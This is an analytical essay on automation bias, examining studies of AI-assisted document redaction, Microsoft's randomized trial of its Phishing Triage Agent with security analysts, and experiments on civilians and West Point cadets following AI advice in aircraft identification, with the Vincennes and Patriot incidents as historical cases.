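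Language models make the explanation problem worse. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) used two inexpensive models to find sentences that American agencies may withhold because they record internal deliberation. They tested the models on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. They were especially interested in a small model that an agency can run on its own machines, because agencies often cannot send unreviewed documents to an outside company. At its best, this model found 80% of the protected sentences, and 54% of the sentences it flagged were protected. The other model, a commercial one, did about as well.

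An official using such a tool would have to catch the fifth it misses herself, and dismiss nearly one false flag for every correct one. Larooij and Graus did not test how people cope with that, but they note that language models can produce plausible but incorrect explanations. The Sandia reviewers saw only a term list and a score. The experiments so far don't show whether a fluent paragraph on why a passage is harmless would persuade reviewers more or give them something to check.

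Critics of AI redaction mostly fear the opposite error, that it will redact too much. The Department of Homeland Security planned to have AI recommend redactions, for staff to review, in 100,000 to 140,000 public records requests by the end of September 2026, according to Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues in FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing* that agencies already redact too much and that a model trained on their past work will do the same. False flags increased reading time in the Sandia excerpts, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that reviewers check them. An official with a large backlog and a strong fear of leaks has less reason to check, because accepting the redaction is quicker and safer for her.

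Feinberg's memo orders the Pentagon to have a limited automated classification capability within 180 days, by early April 2027. If the pilot meets its goals, the system will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which derivative classifiers apply. If an official accepted a wrong suggestion when making one of these decisions, every reviewer who later applied it would repeat the error.

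## Phishing triage by professional security analysts

Many organisations give employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Security staff then work out which reported emails are real attacks, a job they call phishing triage. When an analyst finds an attack, her colleagues can remove copies of the email from other inboxes, block its links and reset stolen passwords. If she decides an email is harmless, she closes the report.

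Most emails that employees report as suspicious are harmless. Microsoft estimates that at least 90% are, and that these are mainly bulk mail and spam. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a study of one large company, employees reported 7,191 emails in 15 months, excluding the researchers' simulated attacks. Of these, 3,531 were benign and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, which leaves 18% that might be dangerous.

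The reports also arrive in bursts. *A Case Study of Phishing Incident Response in an Educational Organization* (Althobaiti, Jenkins and Vaniea, 2021) describes a British university whose help desk received between 2 and 170 phishing-related calls a day in 2019. A member of the security team said the team had nobody to look through the reports. The help desk usually didn't pass an email to specialists if only one person had reported it. Delay is risky because phishing can do damage within minutes of reaching an inbox.

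Organisations already used automatic filters for this work before language models became common. At the company in *Phishing in Organizations*, a filter made more than 90% of the decisions about reported emails. Staff made the other 689 and overruled the filter in 50 of them, or 7%. This 7% doesn't measure the filter's error rate, because staff looked at only a selection of the emails and any filter errors they agreed with went uncounted.

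### How the trial produced wrong advice

Microsoft now sells the Phishing Triage Agent, a classifier built on a language model. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works at Microsoft, tested it with 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. He randomly assigned the analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not.

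| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What analysts saw of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Aided | 56 | Emails that the agent called malicious came first | Its label on the screen, and a short rationale in a file |
| Queue-only | 59 | Same as the aided group | Nothing, and they did not know that an AI had ordered the queue |

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious. For each email, an analyst could open a folder with a screenshot, the full text, a list of links, pictures of what the links led to, and any attachments in a safe form.

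The agent classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create wrong advice to study. He took ten malicious emails, changed the agent's label on each to "harmless", and replaced its rationale with one that would suit a harmless email of the same kind. An email impersonating Microsoft 365, for example, got the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He made sure that nothing in the new rationale obviously contradicted the email. He produced five wrong "malicious" labels by a similar method.

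Each queue contained four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct labels, plus one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious. The agent's "malicious" labels were therefore right 80% of the time and its "harmless" labels 95% of the time. A notice told the aided analysts that these were the agent's approximate accuracy rates on a very large sample. Bono chose the error rates to resemble Microsoft's internal measurements, which suggest that the agent misses about one malicious email in five in normal use, although it made no errors on his 93 emails.

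Introducing errors deliberately also avoids a problem with a classifier's real errors, which may fall on items that people find hard too. In this study, analysts working without AI help missed 17% of the malicious emails chosen for wrong labels and 18% of the other malicious emails, so the two sets were about equally hard.

### Wrong "harmless" and wrong "malicious" labels

The central result compares aided and unaided analysts on the same kinds of email. Each row below gives the share whose answer matched the agent's label. The unaided analysts never saw the label, so their share shows how often people would have given that answer anyway.

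| Agent's label | True class | Matched the label, aided | Matched the label, unaided | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% | +6 points | 0.367 |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% | +6 points | 0.568 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% | +21 points | 0.009 |
| Harmless | Malicious | 46% | 17% | +29 points | 0.001 |

When the AI agent wrongly labeled a malicious email harmless, analysts missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% without AI. When it wrongly labeled a harmless email malicious, they raised a false alarm 54% of the time, compared with 48% without AI. This second difference could easily be due to chance.

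The analysts agreed with wrong "malicious" labels more often (54%) than with wrong "harmless" ones (46%), but the wrong "harmless" labels added more errors. Nearly half of the analysts working without AI had also called the same harmless emails malicious, so the wrong "malicious" labels added few errors. Most of the analysts who missed an attack labeled "harmless" would probably have caught it without the AI.

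At these rates, an average unaided analyst with a queue of five malicious and 20 harmless emails would catch 4.1 of the malicious ones and raise about seven false alarms. An average analyst aided by the agent would also catch 4.1, but would raise about three false alarms. D-prime, calculated from these averages, rises from about 1.3 to 1.9, entirely because there are fewer false alarms. The aided analysts caught slightly more of the attacks that the agent had flagged and far fewer of those it had missed, and the two changes cancelled out.

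Analysts were no better at finding the attack among the 20 emails that the agent called harmless. Their d-prime for these emails was about 1.3 without the labels and 1.2 with them. With the labels, they were more likely to answer "harmless", whether or not the email was harmless.

Each analyst judged only one email with a wrong "harmless" label. The 46% and 17% figures correspond to about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 to 46 points, so some harm is very likely but its size is uncertain. The same calculation for wrong "malicious" labels gives an interval from −13 to +25 points, so the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect there.

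Wrong "harmless" labels added 23 points more error than wrong "malicious" ones, but this difference is also less certain than the p-values suggest, with a rough interval from about −2 to +48. Correct labels showed a similar pattern, with "harmless" moving analysts by 21 points and "malicious" by only 6. The classified excerpts at Sandia provide some further support, since false flags slowed reviewers down and wrong "unclassified" labels did not. The difference is probably real, though it could be considerably smaller in a larger trial. All of these results also depend on a small set of emails, because only ten malicious and five harmless ones carried a wrong label.

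### The queue-only group and the order of the emails

The aided and unaided groups differed in email order as well as labels. Aided analysts first saw the five emails flagged as malicious, then 20 emails that included only one attack. Unaided analysts saw the same mixture in random order, with attacks appearing throughout. People tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), so the aided analysts might have been more likely to miss the attack among the last 20 emails even without labels.

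Bono's study included a queue-only group, which saw the emails in the same order as the aided analysts but without labels. Comparing the two groups would isolate the effect of the labels and rationales. Bono lists this comparison among the planned measurements but reports accuracy on wrong labels only for the aided and unaided groups. The appendix gives the queue-only group's experience levels but not its accuracy, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much of the 29-point increase came from the label and how much from the order.

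Aided analysts spent 53% more time on each malicious email than unaided ones. The paper's table gives the times as 2.8 and 1.9 seconds, but only minutes fit the totals of 50.5 and 56.9 for the whole queue. Bono takes the extra time as a sign that aided analysts were focusing on the real threats. The order of the emails may partly explain it too, because aided analysts met most of the malicious emails at the start, when they were still getting used to the task and would have been slower anyway.

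Differences in experience between the groups are a smaller concern. Analysts with less than a year of experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more malicious emails than others, which Bono attributes to junior staff doing more phishing triage in their daily work. These newer analysts made up 20% of the aided group and 31% of the unaided group, which could account for about one point of the difference in misses.

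### Did the analysts rubber-stamp the agent's labels?

In his summary, Bono writes that the aided analysts were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. His results fit this claim, though a small trial can miss a moderate effect. In the discussion, he claims more broadly that analysts do not simply rubber-stamp "agent verdicts", but his table contradicts this for "harmless" verdicts. Analysts accepted more of these when the verdicts were right and many more when the verdicts were wrong.

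The wrong "harmless" labels made professional analysts much less likely to notice an attack, but 54% of the aided analysts still caught it, even with a plausible rationale for the label available to them.

The analysts also had good reason to accept the agent's labels. A caught attack earned four points in the trial and a correctly cleared email earned one, for a maximum of 40. Someone who accepted every label without opening any emails would score 35. By the percentages in the table, an average analyst would score about 33 with the agent and about 29 without it.

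The accuracy notice leads to the same conclusion for individual emails. Suppose an analyst suspects an email that the agent calls harmless. Unaided analysts judged 83% of the attacks in this pile and 35% of the harmless emails to be malicious. With one attack for every 19 harmless emails, her suspicion would be right only about one time in nine. Even if a missed attack counts four times as much as a false alarm, she does better on average by following the label, unless she has found unusually strong evidence.

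The pay scheme also gave participants a reason to work quickly. Bono ranked them on speed and accuracy, multiplied the two percentile scores, and paid $85 to the top tenth and $35 to anybody below the top 30% who had worked in good faith. An analyst at the 90th percentile for accuracy and the 20th for speed would score 0.18, while one at the 50th percentile for both would score 0.25, so careful checking could reduce a participant's pay. Real analysts also work under time pressure, but their employers can decide how much to apply.

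Many of these misses may therefore have been sensible deference, though they let attackers through all the same.

### Why "harmless" labels might be more persuasive

The labels' stated accuracy can't fully explain why "harmless" labels swayed analysts more than "malicious" ones. Analysts were told that "harmless" was right 95% of the time and "malicious" only 80%. But when an email looked harmless to an unaided analyst and was labeled "malicious", it was malicious about 58% of the time. An analyst who only wanted points would therefore have accepted those "malicious" labels too, yet they hardly changed anyone's answers.

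The content of the rationales may also matter, because some are harder to check than others. In one of Bono's examples, the agent explains a "malicious" verdict by pointing to a fake DocuSign notification with a link to the wrong domain, which an analyst can check by looking at the link. In the "harmless" example, the agent reports that it found no evidence of phishing and says that an unfamiliar sender and an unknown domain reputation are not enough to indicate malice. To refute this, an analyst has to search the whole email for something the agent overlooked.

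The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while annotating data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If rejecting a "harmless" label takes more searching than rejecting a "malicious" one, a similar effect could produce the asymmetry in the phishing trial. But wrong "malicious" rationales should then have been easy to expose, and analysts who could read them still raised false alarms on 54% of those emails.

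The trial can't separate the effect of the agent's rationales from the effect of its labels, because no group received labels without rationales. The rationale was in a separate file, and Bono doesn't report how many analysts opened it, so the label may have accounted for most of the effect. Microsoft has described the agent's explanations as a way for analysts to build trust in its output and avoid repeating manual steps. A convincing explanation has those effects whether the label is right or wrong.

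All the aided analysts were using the agent for the first time, and a session of about 50 minutes can't show whether months of use would make them better or worse at catching its errors.

### The headline gains in speed and accuracy

Bono's summary leads with two much more favourable figures. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their accuracy improved by 77%. Both figures describe what Bono calls the "resolve-benign" protocol, in which the agent closes every email it considers harmless and people review only the rest. The analysts did not work under this protocol. Bono calculated its results by combining the aided analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's own answers on all the others.

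In this calculation, the aided side's productivity is

true positives per minute = (agent's precision × share of correct "malicious" labels that analysts confirm) ÷ minutes per flagged email

where precision is the share of "malicious" labels that are correct. The formula does not include recall, the share of all attacks that the agent flags. An agent that closed half of the attacks unread would get the same productivity score as one that closed none, as long as the emails it did flag were equally often malicious and took equally long to review. The figure therefore measures how efficiently analysts spend their time, and has almost no bearing on how many attacks get through.

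The factor of 6.5 also assumes that the agent makes no errors, as was the case on the 93 test emails, about 12% of which were malicious. With a more realistic 80% precision and recall, and with 20% of emails malicious, the factor falls to 3.1, which is still a large saving. Bono attributes 83% of the saving to shortening the queue and 17% to the labels and rationales.

The 77% is the rise in F1, from 0.53 to 0.93. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Much of the rise comes from the design of the calculation. If the agent never flags a harmless email and analysts see only flagged emails, they cannot raise a false alarm, so precision automatically goes from 42% to 100%.

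When the agent makes realistic errors, F1 rises less, by 48%, and recall drops from 79% to 70%. The agent flags 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, which gives the 70%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates that recall changes by −4 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.497), and concludes that the productivity gains do not come with weaker protection. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8.

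Microsoft has a commercial interest in these numbers. To Bono's credit, he published the table on wrong labels, which reflects badly on the product, but the company's marketing was less careful. When the agent went on general sale in November 2025, Pinkston (2025) announced in *Microsoft Ignite 2025* that it had "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", without the qualification "per minute". Unaided analysts in the trial already found 79% of the malicious emails, so no tool could have helped them find even 1.3 times as many. The announcement also repeats the 77% and the 53%, but leaves out that analysts missed more malicious emails when the agent wrongly labelled them "harmless".

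### When "harmless" labels are worth showing

If people are going to read every email, the useful comparison is between correct and wrong "harmless" labels. A correct one raises the chance of a right decision by 21 points and a wrong one lowers it by 29. Let *q* be the share of "harmless" labels that are wrong. By the break-even reasoning introduced earlier for AI advice in general, these labels stop helping when

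0.21 × (1 − *q*) = 0.29 × *q*

which gives *q* = 0.21 ÷ 0.50, or 42%. This treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. With the trial's own scoring, where an attack counts four times as much, the right-hand side becomes 1.16 × *q* and the break-even falls to about 15%. In the trial, 5% of the "harmless" labels were wrong, so by either standard showing them was worthwhile.

At 5%, the break-even point is reached when a missed attack does about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm may take a few minutes to follow up and delay a newsletter. A missed attack may do no harm, if nobody clicks, or it may give an intruder access to the whole network. Many security managers would put the average ratio well above 14. The break-even ratio also depends on how often "harmless" labels would be wrong in their own queue. If 12% of reports are malicious and the agent has 80% precision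 and recall, under 3% of its "harmless" labels are wrong, and the break-even ratio rises to about 26 to one.

### Closing the "harmless" emails without human review

Bono instead sees little benefit in showing analysts the emails that the agent calls harmless, because the same table shows that they are less careful with those emails. He recommends the resolve-benign protocol, which would save a lot of time but also remove the only human check on phishing emails that the agent misses.

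The trial's percentages allow a rough comparison. If 120 of 1,000 reports are malicious, an agent with 80% precision and recall flags 120 emails, of which 96 are attacks. It calls the other 880 harmless, and 24 of those are attacks.

| Arrangement | Emails people read | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 99 | 21 | 311 |
| Labels on every email | 1,000 | 97 | 23 | 133 |
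| "Harmless" emails closed unread | 120 | 84 | 36 | 13 |
| Labels on flagged emails only, the rest read without labels | 1,000 | 104 | 16 | 313 |

Closing the "harmless" emails unread lets through 13 more attacks than having analysts read every email with the AI's label. It also saves them from reading 880 emails, which would take over 26 hours at the aided analysts' speed of 1.8 minutes each. Catching each additional attack therefore takes about two hours of reading, compared with about four minutes for each attack among the flagged emails. A team that can't keep up with its queue might reasonably spend those hours on other work. At the university that Althobaiti and colleagues studied, often no specialist would have looked at the email even without automatic closing.

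Bono manufactured the agent's misses from attacks that it had recognised, and people working alone caught 83% of them. The agent's real misses might be more deceptive. If attacks that fool the agent also fool most analysts, human review would recover less than the table suggests, and the case would be stronger still.

But Bono's stated reason doesn't support his proposal very well. He argues that review adds little because analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway, but in his trial most of them disagreed with it when it had missed an attack. The finding that a "harmless" label makes people careless is as good a reason to hide the label as to hide the email. If analysts read the unflagged emails as the unaided group did, they would catch the most attacks but raise many more false alarms, according to the estimate in the last row of the table. That estimate is optimistic, because analysts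 would probably guess that the agent had cleared any unflagged email. Mixing flagged and unflagged emails together, or reviewing a random sample of the cleared ones, would be easier to try, but the trial tested neither.

The product already closes some reports without an analyst reading the email. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent resolves reports it classifies as false alarms and leaves those it classifies as malicious open for an analyst. When Microsoft introduced the agent, the company said it typically clears over 95% of submissions. If 12% of an organisation's reports were malicious, as in Bono's sample, an agent that cleared 95% of all reports would have to close more than half of the attacks. The two figures probably come from different organisations with different shares of malicious email, but a customer would need to know its own share before treating a high clearance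 rate as a good result.

Analysts can still look up a closed report, read the agent's reasoning, change its classification, and have the agent apply the correction to similar emails later. But they will mostly correct the mistakes they see. If they review only flagged emails, they will correct false alarms and hardly ever misses, so the agent may become less likely to flag emails over time.

Microsoft's guidance for the preview version also points out that a change in an alert's status is easy to reverse, but reopening a report doesn't recover a password that an employee typed into a fake login page while it was closed. Somebody also has to notice the error before it can be reversed. The university help desk recognised large attacks partly by the number of similar reports arriving in a short time, and if software closes each report as it comes in, staff may no longer see that pattern.

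Microsoft warns that over-reliance on its security AI could result in missed threats, and tells users to check its responses for accuracy. Analysts can't easily do this for emails that the agent has removed from their queue. Microsoft has also extended the agent, in preview, to some alerts about compromised accounts and cloud systems. Bono's trial covered only emails, and the share of wrong "harmless" labels, the harm from a miss and the analysts' ability to catch one could all differ for those alerts.

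## Identifying friendly and enemy aircraft

An air-defence crew that mistakes an airliner for an enemy jet may shoot it down, and a crew that mistakes an enemy for a friend may be attacked. Both errors can kill, whereas a false alarm in phishing triage usually wastes a few minutes. The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot are weapons that track aircraft and missiles by radar and fire at them. Both can identify what they are tracking automatically or leave that to an operator, who considers the object's position, speed and electronic signals, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

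The experiments on this kind of decision use a much simpler task, with pictures instead of radar tracks.

### Ten aircraft and an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by three features: how sharply the wing tapers, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each answer whether they were right.

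Participants then judged ten test aircraft, five easier and five harder. They had 10 or 7 seconds to look at each one, with some features partly or completely hidden, and gave a first answer of "friendly" or "enemy". Next they read a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, that had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. They could then confirm their first answer or change it. In about one in nine trials, they received no recommendation and their first answer was final.

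The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct, so every adviser was right about half the time, however well tested it was supposed to be, which is no better than chance when there are only two possible answers. Participants didn't know this, so it was reasonable for them to take the advice seriously. But anyone who could identify the aircraft better than chance would have scored highest by never switching their answer.

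People switched their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. Because the advice was random, it contradicted the first answer in about half of those trials, and someone following it would switch only in that half. So people may have followed the advice in up to 46% of disagreements.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people's background in it increases. On their theory, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little think they understand it and rely on it too much, and people who know a lot have learned where it fails. They call this a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate their competence.

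They measured familiarity (such as having read about AI in the news), experience (programming and using AI applications) and knowledge (two quiz questions), and combined the three into an index from 0 to 1. A statistical model then estimated how often people at each level switched after advice from an AI:

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
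| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The combined curve comes from a formula in which the log-odds of switching change by 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*², where *x* is the index. A formula of this kind can only rise once and fall once. It peaks at *x* = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, and gives the 16% only at *x* = 1, which nobody scored. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, it gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The high end is also based on few people, as only 25 of 9,016 got both quiz questions fully right.

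The raw switching rates peak earlier, at an index of about 0.2, which is close to the average participant's score. On this reading, the people who know "a little" and rely on AI most are ordinary members of the public.

A larger problem is that the curve shows how often people switched answers, not how often they were wrong. Half of the advice was correct, so someone who switches more often will accept more good corrections and more bad ones. Horowitz and Kahn do report one result on accuracy. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that judgement improved with background, without getting worse first. The claim that a little knowledge makes judgement worse than none therefore has weaker support than the claim that it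 makes people defer more.

Participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right when guessing would give 2.5. Following an adviser is sensible for somebody who is guessing, and people who did better in practice switched less. Those with a perfect practice score switched 18% of the time, and those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched over 25% of the time after AI advice.

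Horowitz and Kahn tested the general public, arguing that there was no reason to expect the junior military staff who identify aircraft to do the task differently. When they later gave the task to future officers, this group did perform differently from the public in the practice round.

### West Point cadets and their civilian peers

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 participants from the original survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

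Kahn and colleagues set out two opposing predictions about automation bias. Officers might defer to AI more than civilians do, because they are under pressure to act fast. (The paper cites reporting that American commanders in the war against Iran used an AI system to get information in minutes that used to take hours or days.) Or officers might defer less, because West Point teaches all cadets about AI and its responsible use. The results favoured the prediction that officers would defer less.

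| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched, according to the descriptive tables | 23% | 14% |
| Switched, according to the text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switched after advice from a well-tested adviser (text) | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched after advice from an adviser still in testing (text) | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Switched after AI advice (text) | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Switched after human advice (text) | 11.1% | 6.1% |

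The switching rates in the text are about half of those in the descriptive tables, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain why. The rates in the tables are shares of all trials with advice, 6,254 for the public and 2,072 for the cadets. Adding the trials without advice to the denominator would only lower the public's rate from 23% to about 20%. Kahn and colleagues may have counted switches in roughly half of the trials, such as those with wrong advice, and divided them by all of the trials. This is a guess, but it would produce rates of about the right size. By either set of figures, cadets switched about 60% as often as the public.

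Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, while the public made almost no distinction. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues see this as the "justified confidence" that West Point tries to teach, in which trust in a system matches its real accuracy. The cadets were considering the right sort of evidence, but the well-tested adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the other, so they were responding to a claim about testing rather than to performance. An officer with this habit will do well if such claims are honest, but could be misled more easily than a civilian if a supplier exaggerates them.

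### Following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice

Kahn and colleagues compared errors using only the AI advice given in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. They report that the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These figures count only trials in which participants switched to the wrong answer, and leave out those in which they had already chosen it.

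The denominators are 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets. These match the number of all easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. About 45% of the public's 7,020 trials had an AI adviser, for example, and half of those is around 1,580. But nobody can follow wrong advice in a trial where the advice is correct. If half of the advice was wrong, the rates look quite different depending on which trials one counts:

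| Trials counted | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | 20 of 516 (3.9%) |
| Those with wrong advice | 143 of about 796 (18%) | 20 of about 258 (8%) |
| Those with wrong advice after a right first answer | 143 of about 414 (35%) | 20 of about 199 (10%) |

The last row is only a rough estimate, because it depends on the assumption that first answers were as accurate as answers in practice. The middle row is more reliable, because Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on 870 trials with wrong advice. After adjusting for practice accuracy, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI, they estimate that the public followed wrong advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%). The cadets' estimate is based on only 20 cases, but the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

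The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, in 45.1% of the public's trials (718 of 1,592) and 44.4% of the cadets' (229 of 516). Only about 796 of the public's trials and 258 of the cadets' had correct advice, so both groups would have rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten.

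This count can't be right as a measure of rejection, since many participants had already given the correct answer and the advice agreed with them. It seems to include everyone who didn't switch, so a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed her mind would be recorded as averse to algorithms in half of her trials. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. They still conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected the cadets from one did not reduce the other, but neither conclusion follows from these counts.

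The cadets may even have accepted useful corrections at a higher rate than the public, which the counts alone don't show. Excluding the non-switchers, the public switched to correct advice in about 78 trials and the cadets in about 29. If first answers were as accurate as practice answers, the public needed correcting in about 382 trials and the cadets in about 59. The cadets would then have accepted about half of the useful corrections, and the public about a fifth.

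A slightly uneven split between correct and wrong advice would change this estimate a lot. The estimate also implies that the public were more willing to switch to wrong advice (35%) than to correct advice (20%), which would be odd. More likely, their first answers in the easier rounds were more accurate than their answers in practice. If they were right about 65% of the time, they would have switched 28% of the time whether the advice was correct or wrong, as people do when they can't tell good advice from bad.

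### Did military education make the difference?

The press took the result as evidence that training helps. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) quotes Horowitz, who says the result suggests training against automation bias "could be effective", though he adds that cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause. They did not train anyone as part of the study or test any cadets before their education began, and the two groups also differed in several other ways.

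The most obvious explanation for why cadets switched less often than the public is that they were better at the task. Somebody who has matched the wing and tail correctly has a reason to keep her answer that somebody who guessed lacks. In the original survey, each additional correct practice answer went with 1.1 percentage points less switching after AI advice. Cadets got about 1.25 more right than the public did, which would account for between one and two points of the nine-point gap in the descriptive tables. Skill probably contributes more than this, because five practice answers are a noisy measure of it, so the regression can't fully adjust for it.

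Some of the public may not have been trying, since they scored only 52% in practice despite having unlimited time, a guide to the features and immediate feedback. Careless participants would switch more or less at random, and would ignore whether the adviser was well tested, as the public did. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course after its director asked them to take part. They earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing, regardless of accuracy, but may still have taken the task more seriously than the public did.

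The time between the surveys also matters, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. But they acknowledge that greater exposure to AI tools accounts for some of the cadets' higher scores on the AI questions.

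The difference in sex ratio probably explains little of the gap, roughly one percentage point. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the public group, and in the original survey women switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often than men. The effect of nationality is harder to assess, because the cadets attended an American academy while the public group came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country.

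The cadets were less swayed than the public by human analysts as well as by AI, and by nearly the same amount. According to the text, they switched 5.6 points less than the public after AI advice and 5.0 points less after human advice. This counts against explanations based on AI in particular, whether cadets learned about it at West Point or from using chatbots, because lessons about the limits of AI would not obviously make anyone more resistant to a human colleague. Skill, effort and a general habit of sticking to one's decisions would make people more resistant to both kinds of advice.

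The regression fits this view. Within the two groups, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong AI advice, and the difference between cadets and the public remained after adjusting for AI background. The curve from the original survey doesn't explain the gap either. The cadets' average index was 0.41, or about 0.39 with the original weights, which is close to the peak of the fitted curve, although Kahn and colleagues write that the cadets start further along it, towards good calibration. Their switching rate of 14% is also lower than the curve predicts at any index value.

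Broader military education could still have helped, for instance by teaching cadets to commit to a decision under time pressure. Researchers could check this by giving the same test in the same year to new cadets, final-year cadets and students at civilian American universities.

Even if education does protect people, the study provides little evidence about those who identify aircraft for a living. The cadets came from an introductory course in international relations and had no special training in the task, so they had little more domain knowledge than the civilians. A later section covers the evidence on whether such knowledge protects people.

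It is also unclear whether the cadets' reluctance to switch would help in a real operations room. It helped them when the adviser was right half the time, but with a highly accurate classifier it would make them miss many correct identifications. Their answers also had no consequences in the experiment, and real stakes may push people further towards their own judgement. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of a study of military decisions that found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where the expected collateral damage was high.

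### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot crews

Kahn and colleagues use the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 to illustrate the danger of rejecting good advice. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement.

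*Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*, a Christian Science Monitor report on the Navy's inquiry, says that the radar did not malfunction. The ship's computer records showed that the airliner was flying more slowly than the crew believed and climbing instead of descending. The crew, unnerved by an earlier clash, apparently misread the figures on their displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. These reports contradict an article published by the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, which says that Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it.

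So the crew misread correct data from the machine, which supports Kahn and colleagues against the Stanley Center. But misreading a speed on a screen is not quite the same as rejecting correct advice. The reports describe correct measurements, and don't mention a "civilian" label that the crew overruled. The distinction matters for prevention, because teaching people to trust an algorithm more would not help someone who has misread it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that after the inquiry, the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and test Aegis operators psychologically.

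The Patriot accidents of 2003 are a clearer case of over-reliance, and they involved trained soldiers. During the invasion of Iraq, the system misclassified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, an operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. CSET attributes this partly to the Army's teaching. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default, drills rewarded speed over judgement, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in it. Crews became used to "trusting the system without question".

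Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Army bought the software. It argues that a better organisational culture would not have prevented the malfunction, which came from a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who programmed it. That may explain why the label was wrong, but not why the operators accepted it. According to CSET, they accepted it because their training had taught them to.

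## Searching images: nuclear safeguards and airport baggage

In the aircraft tests, people saw one aircraft at a time and only had to identify it. An airport screener has to find a threat in the X-ray image of a packed bag before she can judge it. Nuclear safeguards analysts have a similar job. They check that countries use nuclear technology peacefully, partly by searching photographs, satellite images and surveillance footage. According to Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*, analysts can't get through all of this material without software.

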